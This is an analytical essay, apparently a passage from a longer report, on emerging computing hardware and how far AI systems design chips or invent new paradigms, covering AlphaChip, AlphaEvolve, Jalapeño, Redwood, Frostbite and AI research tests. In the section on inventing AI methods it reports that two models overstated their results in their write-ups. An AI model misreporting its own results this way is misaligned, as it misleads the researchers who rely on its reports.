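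**Analog in-memory computing** stores a network's numbers as electrical properties of memory cells and does the arithmetic where they are stored, which avoids moving them. *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes running a speech network with 45 million weights on five IBM chips. For language models, *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism* (Leroux et al., 2025) estimates that a different design could run attention, the operation that relates words to each other, up to 100 times faster than GPUs and with up to 10,000 times less energy. But these figures come from simulated hardware and cover only one operation, so the time and energy used by the rest of the model limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

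**Neuromorphic chips** imitate the brain by having artificial neurons communicate only when they have a signal to send. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) describes a 370-million-parameter language model adapted to one of these chips. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. Since the neuromorphic chip ran a different kind of model, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the hardware. The comparison also leaves out the large GPUs in data centers, which serve many users at once and run models thousands of times bigger.

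**Thermodynamic computing** uses random electrical noise in a circuit to generate samples that a digital chip would have to calculate. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič et al., 2025) estimated that such a machine could match GPUs on a simple test, generating tiny pictures of clothes, with about 10,000 times less energy. The machine had not yet been built. It is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to large language models, because most of their computation is not sampling.

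**Reversible computing**, the only one of the five candidates that might get past Landauer's limit, is the least developed for AI. The startup Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits used. The chip tested the principle on simple circuits and ran no AI workload, so its performance on AI can't be compared with a GPU's.

The evidence for premise four is therefore mixed. All of these technologies are behind GPUs as complete systems for running large AI models, but several may be ahead on a particular operation. The photonic processor also shows that a new technology can start within a factor of two of the existing one on one measure, if it reuses enough of the existing technology.

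### Which delays could more thinking shorten?

An AI that thinks much faster than people could have helped most with design problems. Researchers found a way around impure nanotubes that needed no new material, and an AI might have found it years earlier. IBM's cache memory was also largely a design problem, and other researchers later got around the gates that failed to reset by inventing a different kind of Josephson logic. IBM also went a long time without settling whether to make the junctions from lead or niobium, and a good manager, human or AI, might have decided sooner.

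Better ideas alone would probably not have saved the Josephson computer, though. IBM started setting up its production line in 1981 and did not show that it worked until mid-1983. Even if IBM had started with a finished memory design, the lead over silicon would have fallen to about threefold by then. The basic unit of Josephson memory also has a fixed physical size, which makes the memory hard to shrink whatever the design.

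Manufacturing problems are harder to solve by reasoning alone. The 2019 nanotube chip took more than 100 processing steps, and engineers had to experiment to learn how to remove clumps of nanotubes without tearing the good ones off the wafer. Brighter light sources for lithography also took many rounds of building and testing. Simulation can narrow down what to try only if the simulator already includes the effect that causes the problem.

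Money can shorten some of these delays by letting a factory try many variants at once. DARPA's $61 million for nanotubes was about a hundredth of what ASML says it spent developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so nanotubes might have progressed faster with a larger budget. An AI with a convincing design could perhaps attract investment on ASML's scale. But although parallel experiments reduce the number of rounds needed, each round still takes as long, because a transistor that drifts over months of use has to be tested for long enough to detect the drift.

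## How do AI systems search for chip designs today?

AI now helps design chips at every level, from placing memory blocks to planning a processor's basic architecture. The best-documented results are all for digital silicon chips, so they mainly show how well AI can improve the kind of hardware already in use.

### The layers of a chip design

Engineers turn an idea for a chip into something a factory can make in three main layers:

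- The architecture is the overall plan: what kinds of processing units the chip has, how much memory sits next to them, and how data moves between them.
- The circuit description is code, in a language such as Verilog, that states what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software called a synthesis tool turns this code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
- The physical layout gives the position of every gate and the path of every wire. The designers send the finished layout to the factory at tape-out.

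For a chip that multiplies matrices, the architects might choose 64 cores, each with its own memory. Circuit designers would then write the code for the multipliers inside each core, and layout engineers would place those multipliers close enough to the memory for signals to arrive in time. Engineers also put a great deal of effort into verification, or checking that the circuits meet the specification, because a mistake that reaches manufacture is very expensive.

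The layers differ in how easily a computer can score a proposal. Software can measure the total length of wire in a layout almost immediately. It can also check whether a rewritten circuit still gives the right answers and estimate its size and power use. An architectural idea starts as a description in words, and nobody knows how fast the chip would run until someone models it.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

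*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, describes Google's AlphaChip, which does floorplanning, the part of layout that decides where a chip's large blocks go. There are too many floorplans to try them all, since 1,000 blocks can fill 1,000 positions in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, and conventional software fits the small components around them. The finished layout gets a score, which is worse if it has long wires or crowded areas, and AlphaChip learns from many such scores which placements tend to work. It also trains on earlier chip blocks to do better on new ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans at least as good as those that took engineers months.

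Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and an older search technique often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. *Nature* let the original paper stand and published an addendum with more detail on the method.

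The reply is partly convincing, because learning from earlier chips was the main point of AlphaChip. But outsiders could not have repeated that training, since Google keeps its chip designs secret. *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that AlphaChip later improved the layouts of three generations of Google's TPU. That is good evidence that its layouts work in real products, but it doesn't show whether the best conventional software would have done as well on the same blocks.

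### AlphaEvolve and a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, runs an evolutionary search on code, including code that describes circuits. Like Thompson's search, it scores each version with an automatic test, but it uses a Gemini language model to propose changes rather than making them at random.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplier, which engineers had already optimized heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google said in 2025 that the change would go into an upcoming TPU. However, the team also reported that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

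AlphaEvolve had a clearer effect on software. It made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

### AI's part in OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, is for inference, which means running trained models rather than training them. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because its own models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which parts. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that the companies had disclosed few details.

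OpenAI gave more detail in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It reported that AI explored ways to implement the design and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. AI also improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip and stay on schedule. Once the chip existed, engineers used OpenAI's coding agent to get three models that were not in the original plan running well on it within two months. For selected parts of one of these models, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

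In November, OpenAI called the improvements to Jalapeño's circuits expert-level and reported significant gains from using the same approach on AMD's hardware. Its models also improved existing processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

It is hard to tell how much time AI saved. 新智元 puts the usual development time for a high-performance chip of this kind at 18 to 24 months, at least twice the nine months given for this one. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, and still calls that extremely fast. The extra seven months or so probably went into building the team and deciding what kind of chip to make. Comparisons with other chips depend on whether their figures include such work.

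OpenAI also had experienced people. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware program, worked on TPUs at Google for nearly nine years and then worked at Lightmatter, which developed the photonic processor. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge.

Jalapeño seems very good. OpenAI reports that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and responded 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly. Shan and colleagues, whose company SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark, say it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several open models. The advantage is mostly in efficiency and speed of response. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400, so on the largest model in the test, each Jalapeño did only about three-quarters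 as much work at peak as a GB300.

OpenAI attributes these gains mainly to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the resulting architecture, in which each of 64 core slices has its own slice of memory. In its June and August accounts, OpenAI credits AI with faster implementation, better circuits and better code, but not with choosing this architecture.

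### Redwood, from a written specification to an FPGA

The startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had done nearly all of the design work below the architecture level for a chip called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the system produced all of the circuit code, verification tests, firmware and kernels in under two weeks. If the architects change the specification, the system can usually produce and recheck a new version in under 48 hours.

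Nobody has manufactured Redwood. A version called Redwood Nano runs language models such as Qwen on an FPGA at 250 MHz, and Architect Labs says the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs. The company also projected how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometer process, the same class of process used for NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. It projected that Redwood would have 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and use 1.9 times less power, which the company gives as 3.4 times the performance per watt.

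All of these figures come from the company. The Jetson's performance was measured, but Redwood's is an estimate that must account for the large differences in speed and power use between an FPGA and a manufactured chip. The Jetson Orin Nano is also an entry-level product that NVIDIA announced in 2022. The projected advantage is therefore weak evidence that AI designs better chips than people do, but the FPGA is much better evidence that AI can turn a specification into a complex circuit that works.

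Sankaralingam cites similar work by Design Conductor, an AI agent that took a RISC-V processor from a short list of requirements to a layout ready for tape-out in 12 hours. The processor's design was conventional, so the agent's achievement was implementing it quickly.

### An "idea factory" for architecture

Sankaralingam proposes that AI should also invent the architecture. He estimates that for each generation, a large chip company tries thousands of settings, such as memory sizes, but considers only 50 to 100 designs that differ in structure. He argues that companies therefore miss good ideas for years. For example, when a chip runs a language model, computing speed limits how fast it can process the prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it can generate the answer. Chips specialized for one phase or the other could have raised throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times, but chipmakers kept selling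 a single design for both.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip makes this example less convincing. Its designers knew about the two phases, still chose one chip for both, and got excellent results. Chipmakers may have missed an opportunity, but using a single design was not necessarily a mistake.

The idea factory would generate designs in six steps:

1. An AI model extracts a problem from published research or from measurements of chips in use. It writes down the context, the symptom and the constraint that rules out an easy solution.
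2. An "architect" agent works out the cause and proposes a mechanism, such as a new table or buffer. Its instructions forbid it from merely adjusting existing settings.
3. Another agent checks whether the mechanism would solve the problem, whether it breaks any physical or logical limits, and whether it is already known. Proposals that fail go back with an explanation.
4. The system uses each solved problem to generate new ones.
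5. Several architect agents tackle each problem with different amounts of randomness, so that some proposals are cautious and others speculative.
6. For important decisions, agents with different specialties, such as circuits, workloads and manufacturing, criticize each proposal separately.

In the fourth step, the most unusual one, agents take on different roles. Suppose the system has improved a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. A "systems architect" looks for whatever will now slow the chip down most. A "mathematician" looks for the same underlying problem in another field, such as genomics or finance. A "contrarian physicist" looks for a way to make the cache unnecessary.

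The contrarian is the part of the system that comes closest to searching for new paradigms. However, its prompt already lists some radical answers, including doing calculations inside the memory, so if it suggested in-memory computing, it would be following a hint from the prompt.

A weekly funnel would then select the best designs, typically from 10,000 candidates. Quick checks for basic errors would leave 2,000, and a panel of AI reviewers would reduce these to 500. Increasingly detailed models and simulations would cut the number to 100, then 20, then 5, and one or two would move on towards manufacture. These numbers are planned, and Sankaralingam reports an actual output of more than 250 ideas a day, or about 1,750 a week. One or two final designs a week would still be 50 to 100 a year, far more than a company could afford to manufacture, so somebody would have to choose among them.

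Even 10,000 candidates a week, or about half a million a year, would cover almost none of the possible designs. Sankaralingam imagines a simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings that can each take ten values. That gives 2²⁰ × 10³⁰, or about 10³⁶ designs (the paper gives 10³⁹, which seems to be a slip). His comparison with chess engines, which examine enormous numbers of positions, is therefore a little misleading. The idea factory can only work if the models are good at proposing promising designs.

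### Can AI models invent good architectures?

Sankaralingam tested this on 95 papers from two leading computer architecture conferences, ISCA 2025 and HPCA 2026. One AI model read the first three pages of each paper and wrote a description of the problem that left out the solution. A separate check screened the descriptions for hints of the paper's solution, and people also checked the descriptions. A second model then proposed five solutions to each problem, for a total of 475 runs. A third model compared each proposal with the full paper.

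The judge rated 471 of the 475 proposals viable. Of those, it classified 232 as matching the authors' mechanism and 239 as solving the problem in a different way. Each proposal took 10 to 20 minutes.

The share of proposals judged viable is probably too high. The AI judge was instructed to pass only proposals worthy of ISCA and to fail merely incremental ideas, yet it passed 99% of them. ISCA's human reviewers reject most submissions, so the AI judge was almost certainly too lenient. Nobody built or simulated the 239 alternatives as part of this test, so some might turn out to be slow or impractical.

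The 232 matches are stronger evidence, because the judge could compare each one with a solution that human experts had already developed and tested. The paper describes these matches as exact, but some may be looser, because the judge was also told to count mechanisms that worked differently but relied on the same insight. The model could have recalled others from its training data. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data runs to May 2025, and some of the papers may have been online by then.

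The paper is also inconsistent about its results. It gives the success rate as 95%, although 471 out of 475 is 99%. Elsewhere it reports that 32% of 165 runs rediscovered the known solution and 64% found a valid alternative, but it doesn't explain how these runs relate to the 475. Depending on which figures are used, the models rediscovered the known solution in roughly a third to a half of runs, which is impressive if little of it came from memory.

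However, people had already found the problems in the 95 papers, and Sankaralingam argues that finding the right problem is now the scarce skill in computer architecture. Describing a bottleneck well can make the solution much easier to see. The system generated three new problems for each one it solved, but the paper doesn't report whether experts thought the new problems were worth solving.

The paper's introduction also promises evidence that automated systems find architectures two to three times better than human ones, but its experiments don't provide any. They cover summarizing papers, proposing mechanisms and building performance models, but none compares how a newly invented architecture and a human design perform. Sankaralingam gives only a 55% chance that the best automated AI chip will deliver more than twice the performance per dollar of the best conventional one.

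### How much of the loop does AI close?

For hardware to improve the AI that designs it, somebody has to choose a problem, invent an architecture, write and check the circuits, lay them out, manufacture the chip and program it. Then the AI has to run on that chip. Each system covers a different part of this loop.

| System | What AI contributes | What people supply | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
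| AlphaChip | Positions of large blocks | Architecture, circuits and the scoring rule | TPUs in use |
| AlphaEvolve | Changes to one TPU circuit, and faster kernels | The original code, the tests and the final check | Kernel in use; circuit planned for a TPU |
| Jalapeño | Better circuits, faster design and verification, and kernels | Goals, architecture and much of the engineering | Working samples |
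| Redwood | Circuit code, verification, firmware and kernels | Architectural specification | FPGA |
| Idea factory | Architectural ideas and new problems | Starting problems, prompts and standards for judging | Written proposals |

AlphaChip comes closest to a full self-improvement loop in hardware, because Google trains and runs AI on the TPUs that AlphaChip helped lay out. But layout is a small part of what makes a TPU good, and people did most of the rest.

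Jalapeño could create a larger feedback loop once OpenAI's models run on it and help design its successors. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that the chip isn't designed for training new models, which leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and others. Cheaper inference would still help with chip design, because OpenAI could run more copies of its AI engineers for the same money, but it would do less to make each copy more capable. In August 2026, the second generation of the chip was already deep in development while the first was months from deployment, so the AI helping to design the second must have been running mainly on other companies' chips.

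The time between design and use also limits how fast this loop can run. Shan and colleagues say work on Jalapeño started in the middle of 2024, so tape-out came in late 2025. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. With the nine months of design, the cycle takes about 22 months, and it would still have taken about 13 if AI had done the design instantly. AI can also shorten some of the work after tape-out, especially the programming, but manufacturing and testing take up part of that time.

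Redwood and the idea factory could in principle be combined. The idea factory would write the specification, a system like Architect Labs' would turn it into circuits on an FPGA, and measurements from the FPGA would show which predictions were wrong. In April 2026, Sankaralingam gave a 65% chance that within two years a paper would show AI taking a chip from a description of its workload to tape-out. The architecture would have to be based on a new idea, and people could set only the goals and constraints.

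## Has an AI system found a new paradigm yet?

No AI system has yet found a way of building computers or AI that is new in principle and also beats GPUs and trained neural networks at AI work. Some have done part of this. To compare them, we can ask four questions of each:

- Did the AI choose the underlying principle, or did people?
- Was the principle new?
- Has anyone built the result?
- Does it do AI work better than the incumbent?

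| Case | Did AI choose the principle? | Was it new? | Has anyone built it? | Is it better at AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, a processor | Probably | No | No | Not shown |
| Princeton's radio chips | No | No | Yes | Does no AI work |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Partly | Unclear for some designs | No | Does no AI work |
| Training methods in Epoch AI's test | Yes | Not shown | Yes, in software | No, well short of a human method |

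If an AI revived a forgotten human idea and the result overtook GPUs, self-improvement could continue just as if the idea were new. But the supply of forgotten ideas is finite, so an AI that could only revive old ones might eventually run out.

### Frostbite and interaction nets

Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes how AI agents took a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs, from a first concept to the layout file that a factory would need. The same startup was behind Redwood, the chip for which two people wrote the architecture and AI did the rest. For Frostbite, AI agents worked on the architecture too.

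Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation that Yves Lafont described in 1990. A program is a network of small nodes, and the computer runs it by replacing connected pairs of nodes according to fixed rules. Whole numbers are a simple example, and Xie (2023), in *Programming with Interaction Nets*, starts with them too. Let the node Z stand for zero, and let each S node in front of it add one, so that 2 is S–S–Z. An Add node connects to two numbers and to the place where the answer will go. Addition needs two rules:

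- When Add meets an S, the S moves over to the answer, and Add moves on to the next node of the first number.
- When Add meets Z, both disappear, and the second number joins the end of the answer.

To calculate 2 + 1, Add moves two S nodes to the answer, then reaches Z and attaches the second number, S–Z. This takes three steps and gives S–S–S–Z, or 3. Calculating 2 + 2 also takes three steps, and the program can run both sums at the same time.

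Each node has one main connection, its principal port, and a rule applies only where two principal ports meet, so no node can belong to two such pairs at once. The computer can therefore rewrite the pairs in any order, or all together, and get the same answer.

Ordinary programs have no such guarantee, since two parts of a program may change the same variable. A conventional CPU has to work out which instructions depend on each other while the program is running, and a chip with many cores also has to keep the cores' copies of the data consistent. The circuitry for this takes up area and uses power, and a chip for interaction nets can leave out much of it.

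Architect Labs illustrates the benefit with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The interaction net needs 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must happen one after another is only 262 steps. On average, about 12 rewrites can run at each step, so adding processing units could make this program at most about 12 times faster.

### Who chose interaction nets?

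The agents probably did, although people picked the programs that the chip should run well. According to Architect Labs, the agents worked through research papers and benchmarks, compared ideas using simple models in Python, and narrowed them down to one. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that they "eventually landed on interaction nets".

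The test programs may have steered the agents a little, although the company says the agents had "zero architectural priors", meaning no starting design. People had grouped these programs by how each one organizes its work, for example as many independent pieces or as one long chain. Thinking about processors in those terms comes close to asking for hardware that finds parallel work easily, which is what interaction nets do best.

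The team deleted the agents' first design document, which was 141 pages long, after the first version of the circuits because many of its estimates were badly wrong. Swarms of agents then proposed changes and tested them on a fast software model of the whole chip. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 58 ideas were considered and 37 kept. One feature that nobody had asked for lets an idle part of the chip take work from a busy neighbor, or switch itself off if there is none to take. Software has shared work in a similar way since the 1990s, so the agents seem to have applied a known technique to hardware.

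The main principle wasn't new either. Besides Lafont's work, Mago (1976) had designed a network of microprocessors that ran programs by a related kind of rewriting, and expected its performance to grow almost in proportion to its size. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (Hassan, Mackie and Sato, 2015) describes a data structure and a low-level language for running such nets. Frostbite's programs are written in Vine, which already compiled to interaction nets when InfoQ covered it in March 2025 (*New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets*).

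Vine comes from Tendrils Compute, a four-person company in Cambridge, England, that is also developing an interaction-net processor. The company announced $30 million in funding for the processor eight days before Frostbite appeared, as Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) reports. So people had the principle, the language and the plan for a chip before the agents finished theirs.

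The agents' work was still valuable because they picked a neglected idea out of a large literature and developed it into a complete layout. Tendrils had published no hardware benchmarks or tape-out date. Human engineers also often find paradigms by developing existing ideas. For example, the researchers who first trained neural networks on GPUs had invented neither neural networks nor GPUs.

Frostbite is also a smaller change than an optical computer would be, because it is still a digital silicon chip with ordinary transistors. If interaction nets use those transistors better, they give silicon chips more room to improve, but they don't remove silicon's physical limits.

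### How strong was the baseline?

Architect Labs' main result is that Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing CPU core across 25 programs. The agents could use ten of these programs to tune the design, and on those ten the average was 6.02 times. On the other 15 it was 3.83 times, which is the better estimate of how Frostbite would do on a new program.

Even 3.83 may be a little high. Some of the 15 programs closely resemble ones that the agents tuned on. For instance, the 15 include quicksort, and the agents could tune on mergesort. Architect Labs also added five of the 15 later, including a Kalman filter and a file decompressor, and a set extended partway through a project is weaker evidence than one fixed at the start. Three of the programs follow a standard benchmark suite but handle 1/64 as much data, which could favor a chip that keeps its data in small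 local memories.

The company describes the rival core as a modern "superscalar" CPU, which means only that it can start more than one instruction at a time. According to Faisal, it can start two, and it runs instructions strictly in the order they appear. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) also identifies it as an in-order core. The fastest CPUs run instructions out of order whenever that saves time. TechSpot compares the rival to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks. The company won't name the rival core, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

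A simple core is easy to beat on speed but fairly hard to beat on performance per watt, because it lacks the power-hungry circuits that reorder instructions. Frostbite's efficiency would probably have looked even better against a large desktop core. The speed comparison deserves more suspicion, because it sets a cluster of four processing tiles against a single core. The cluster measures 0.792 square millimeters and the core 0.895, and the company reports that the cluster delivers 8.77 times the performance per unit of area. Taken together, the company's figures imply that the cluster does nearly eight times as much work per second on about 1.7 times the power. Four copies of the core would narrow the speed gap on any program that can use them all.

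No one has manufactured Frostbite, so all its power figures come from models. Such estimates can be too optimistic. Faisal reports a clock speed of 800 MHz after synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, a drop of more than a third.

### Would Frostbite help AI?

Frostbite is unlikely to replace GPUs. Matrix multiplication was one of the ten programs that could be tuned, but Frostbite was compared with a small CPU core, and GPUs are far more efficient than such cores at matrix multiplication.

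Frostbite might help with the rest of an AI agent's work, such as running code, searching files and calling other programs, which happens mostly on CPUs. Nexithon Technologies cites a 2025 paper in which this work took up to 90.6% of the total time in some tasks. By Amdahl's law, a processor that did this work four times as fast would finish such a task in about a third of the time. However, 90.6% is an extreme case, and Frostbite's results are for performance per watt rather than speed.

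Software is the bigger obstacle, because Frostbite can't run programs made for today's CPUs. Somebody would have to rewrite an agent's tools in Vine first. Engineers who discussed Tendrils' plans online listed earlier parallel processors that had required programmers to start again, such as the Transputer and the PlayStation 3's Cell. This objection is weaker than it used to be, because AI systems can already write fast code for unfamiliar chips. If they could also translate large programs reliably, a new kind of processor could come into use without people first spending years rewriting software for it.

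### Radio chips that people struggle to understand

Factories have already made some strange designs generated by AI, though for radio chips rather than computer chips. A radio chip needs metal structures that guide, filter and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton wanted to search all possible shapes instead, and described its method in *Nature Communications* in 2024.

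The method divides an area of the chip into small squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. Simulating the electromagnetic field for each pattern is slow, so Sengupta's group trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict almost immediately how a new pattern would affect a signal. A search algorithm then tries many patterns and keeps the ones closest to what the engineer asked for, and the whole process takes minutes.

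The resulting shapes look almost random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, although they can work better than conventional ones. He also said the AI makes mistakes that human designers still have to correct. The group had amplifiers with these structures made, and measurements confirmed that they worked over a wide range of frequencies.

This is much better evidence than a simulation, but of a different ability. People decided that the chip should guide radio waves with patterned metal, and they set the grid and the target. The AI found shapes that no engineer would have drawn, and they all obey the same well-understood equations. Thompson's evolved circuit was just as hard to understand, but it depended on the quirks of one chip, whereas the radio designs come from general physics and should work on every copy.

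The same approach already works for optical components. In 2015, researchers at Stanford demonstrated a computer-designed component, a few thousandths of a millimeter across, that separates two wavelengths of light. Methods like this could quickly improve the parts of an optical computer once people had decided to build one, but they would not have produced the idea of building it.

### Designs for gravitational-wave detectors

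Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari gave a search more freedom in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Existing detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms at right angles, and recombine them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the recombined light.

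Krenn and colleagues deliberately started with a simulated detector that had many more mirrors, lasers and beam splitters than it needed. Their algorithm adjusted the settings of every component to make the detector more sensitive. A mirror that ends up letting all the light through has no effect, so the researchers can remove it. The algorithm could therefore change the detector's whole layout through many small adjustments.

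It found many designs that beat a planned upgrade of LIGO in simulation, and the researchers published 50 of the best. Some were very hard to interpret. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that one added a three-kilometer ring in which light circulates before leaving the detector. The researchers needed months to work out why this helped. The design seemed to use a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that the design could have made LIGO 10–15% more sensitive from the beginning.

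So the algorithm arrived at a physical principle that nobody had given it, though the principle turned out to be old. Others among the 50 may contain something new, but it's hard to tell until somebody understands them.

A search like this could find a better arrangement of lasers and mirrors for doing arithmetic. But it can use only the parts that people put in the simulator, and it needs a single score that rises smoothly as the design improves. For a detector, that score is sensitivity, which covers most of what physicists want. The score for a new kind of computer might not rise at all until its memory, arithmetic and software all worked.

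### Inventing methods of building AI

A new paradigm could also be a new way of building AI on existing chips, which the AI can test without waiting for a factory. Searches for such methods have had some success. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations. The search produced small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, so it rediscovered the existing paradigm. The researchers had helped by dividing each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and by including operations that suit neural networks.

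A later search found something both new and useful. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by Xiangning Chen and colleagues, describes Lion, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Lion is simpler than the standard rule, needs less memory, and did as well or better on many tasks. But the search started from the standard rule, and people simplified the result. Lion improves the training of neural networks, so it is well within the existing paradigm.

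In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether a general AI model could invent a training method without a search space prepared by people. It asked models to match the performance of a recent human method they had never seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

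Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had the idea behind the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent such a method. The results do suggest that finding the idea was only part of the difficulty, because the models still fell short of the people who had made it work.

The comparison also favors the human side, because Epoch AI picked a human method that had succeeded. Many human researchers were trying to improve training at the same time, and most didn't invent that method either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and budget and count how many got past 15%.

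Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar divide between engineering and judgment. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and the researchers may have preferred their own approaches because they had already answered the questions. Still, the result fits Anthropic's report that its models do much worse when they must choose their own goals.

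None of these tests measured whether a model could find a new paradigm. Finding a better training method is a far smaller step than replacing neural networks, so models that struggled with the smaller step in mid-2026 seem unlikely to have managed the larger one. But the two steps might require somewhat different abilities, because improving a method that experts have already refined takes careful experiments, while the first version of a new paradigm can be crude as long as the idea is right.

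### Can AI originate a paradigm at all?

Sankaralingam, who proposed the idea factory, thinks reasoning models are more likely than people to find the next paradigm shift in computer architecture. He argues that past shifts used ideas from other fields, and that a model trained on a wide range of text from every field should be better at borrowing such ideas than an architect who has spent a career in one.

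Frostbite gives this some support. Lafont developed interaction nets from work in mathematical logic, a field far from chip design, and the agents used them in a processor. But people at Tendrils had already made the same connection, so the agents didn't find something that specialists had missed. It would be more convincing if an AI made a useful connection between two fields that nobody had made before.

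Sankaralingam concedes that quantum or neuromorphic computing may need physical insight that doesn't come from reading. Optical computing probably does too. A model could learn from papers that light can multiply numbers, but there may be no written record of whether a particular material can switch light using little enough energy.

*LLMs can't jump*, a position paper, makes a more fundamental objection. It draws on Einstein's account of how theories arise, in which a scientist begins with experience, leaps to axioms that logic alone could not have produced, and then deduces consequences to compare with experience. The paper argues that language models are good at finding patterns and at deduction but have no mechanism for the leap. On this view, even a brilliant proof by a language model would not be a counterexample, because it would start from axioms that people laid down.

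This objection may well hold for general relativity, but a new kind of computer usually doesn't require new physics. The Josephson computer, carbon nanotube transistors and photonic processors all rely on physics that scientists knew before engineers started building. The engineers had to see that a known effect could do a job in a computer, and the agents that picked interaction nets did something close to that. The objection is stronger for a paradigm that depends on an effect nobody has discovered yet.

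A more moderate position is that people will keep making the fundamental changes while AI does most of the work in between. That matches nearly all the cases so far. For the radio chips, the detectors and Lion, people defined the problem and a machine searched for solutions within that definition. Frostbite fits less well, because people supplied the goals but probably not the principle. If this division of labor lasted, it would support the weak version of the argument against compounding, but the pace of paradigm shifts would depend on people, who wouldn't get faster each time the AI improved.

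Researchers could test the disagreement by training a model only on material from before some discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested doing this with knowledge up to 1911 and asking for general relativity. For computing, the cutoff could be 1989 and the task could be to devise new models of parallel computation. This would be hard to do well, because much less text exists from before 1990 than today's models train on, and later knowledge can easily slip in through mislabeled documents.

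Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report, consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to forecast. The record so far is also too short to help much. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers find a successful new computing paradigm about once every ten years on average. AI agents working at that rate for one year would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they were ten times as fast, the chance would still be 37%. A first year without a discovery is therefore some evidence that agents are not already much better than people at finding paradigms, but almost no evidence against their being about as good.

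## How could an AI establish that a novel design works?

An idea for a new computer is of little use until someone establishes that it works. In mathematics, software can establish on its own that a result is correct. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The proof was written in Lean, so checking it didn't require building a quantum computer.

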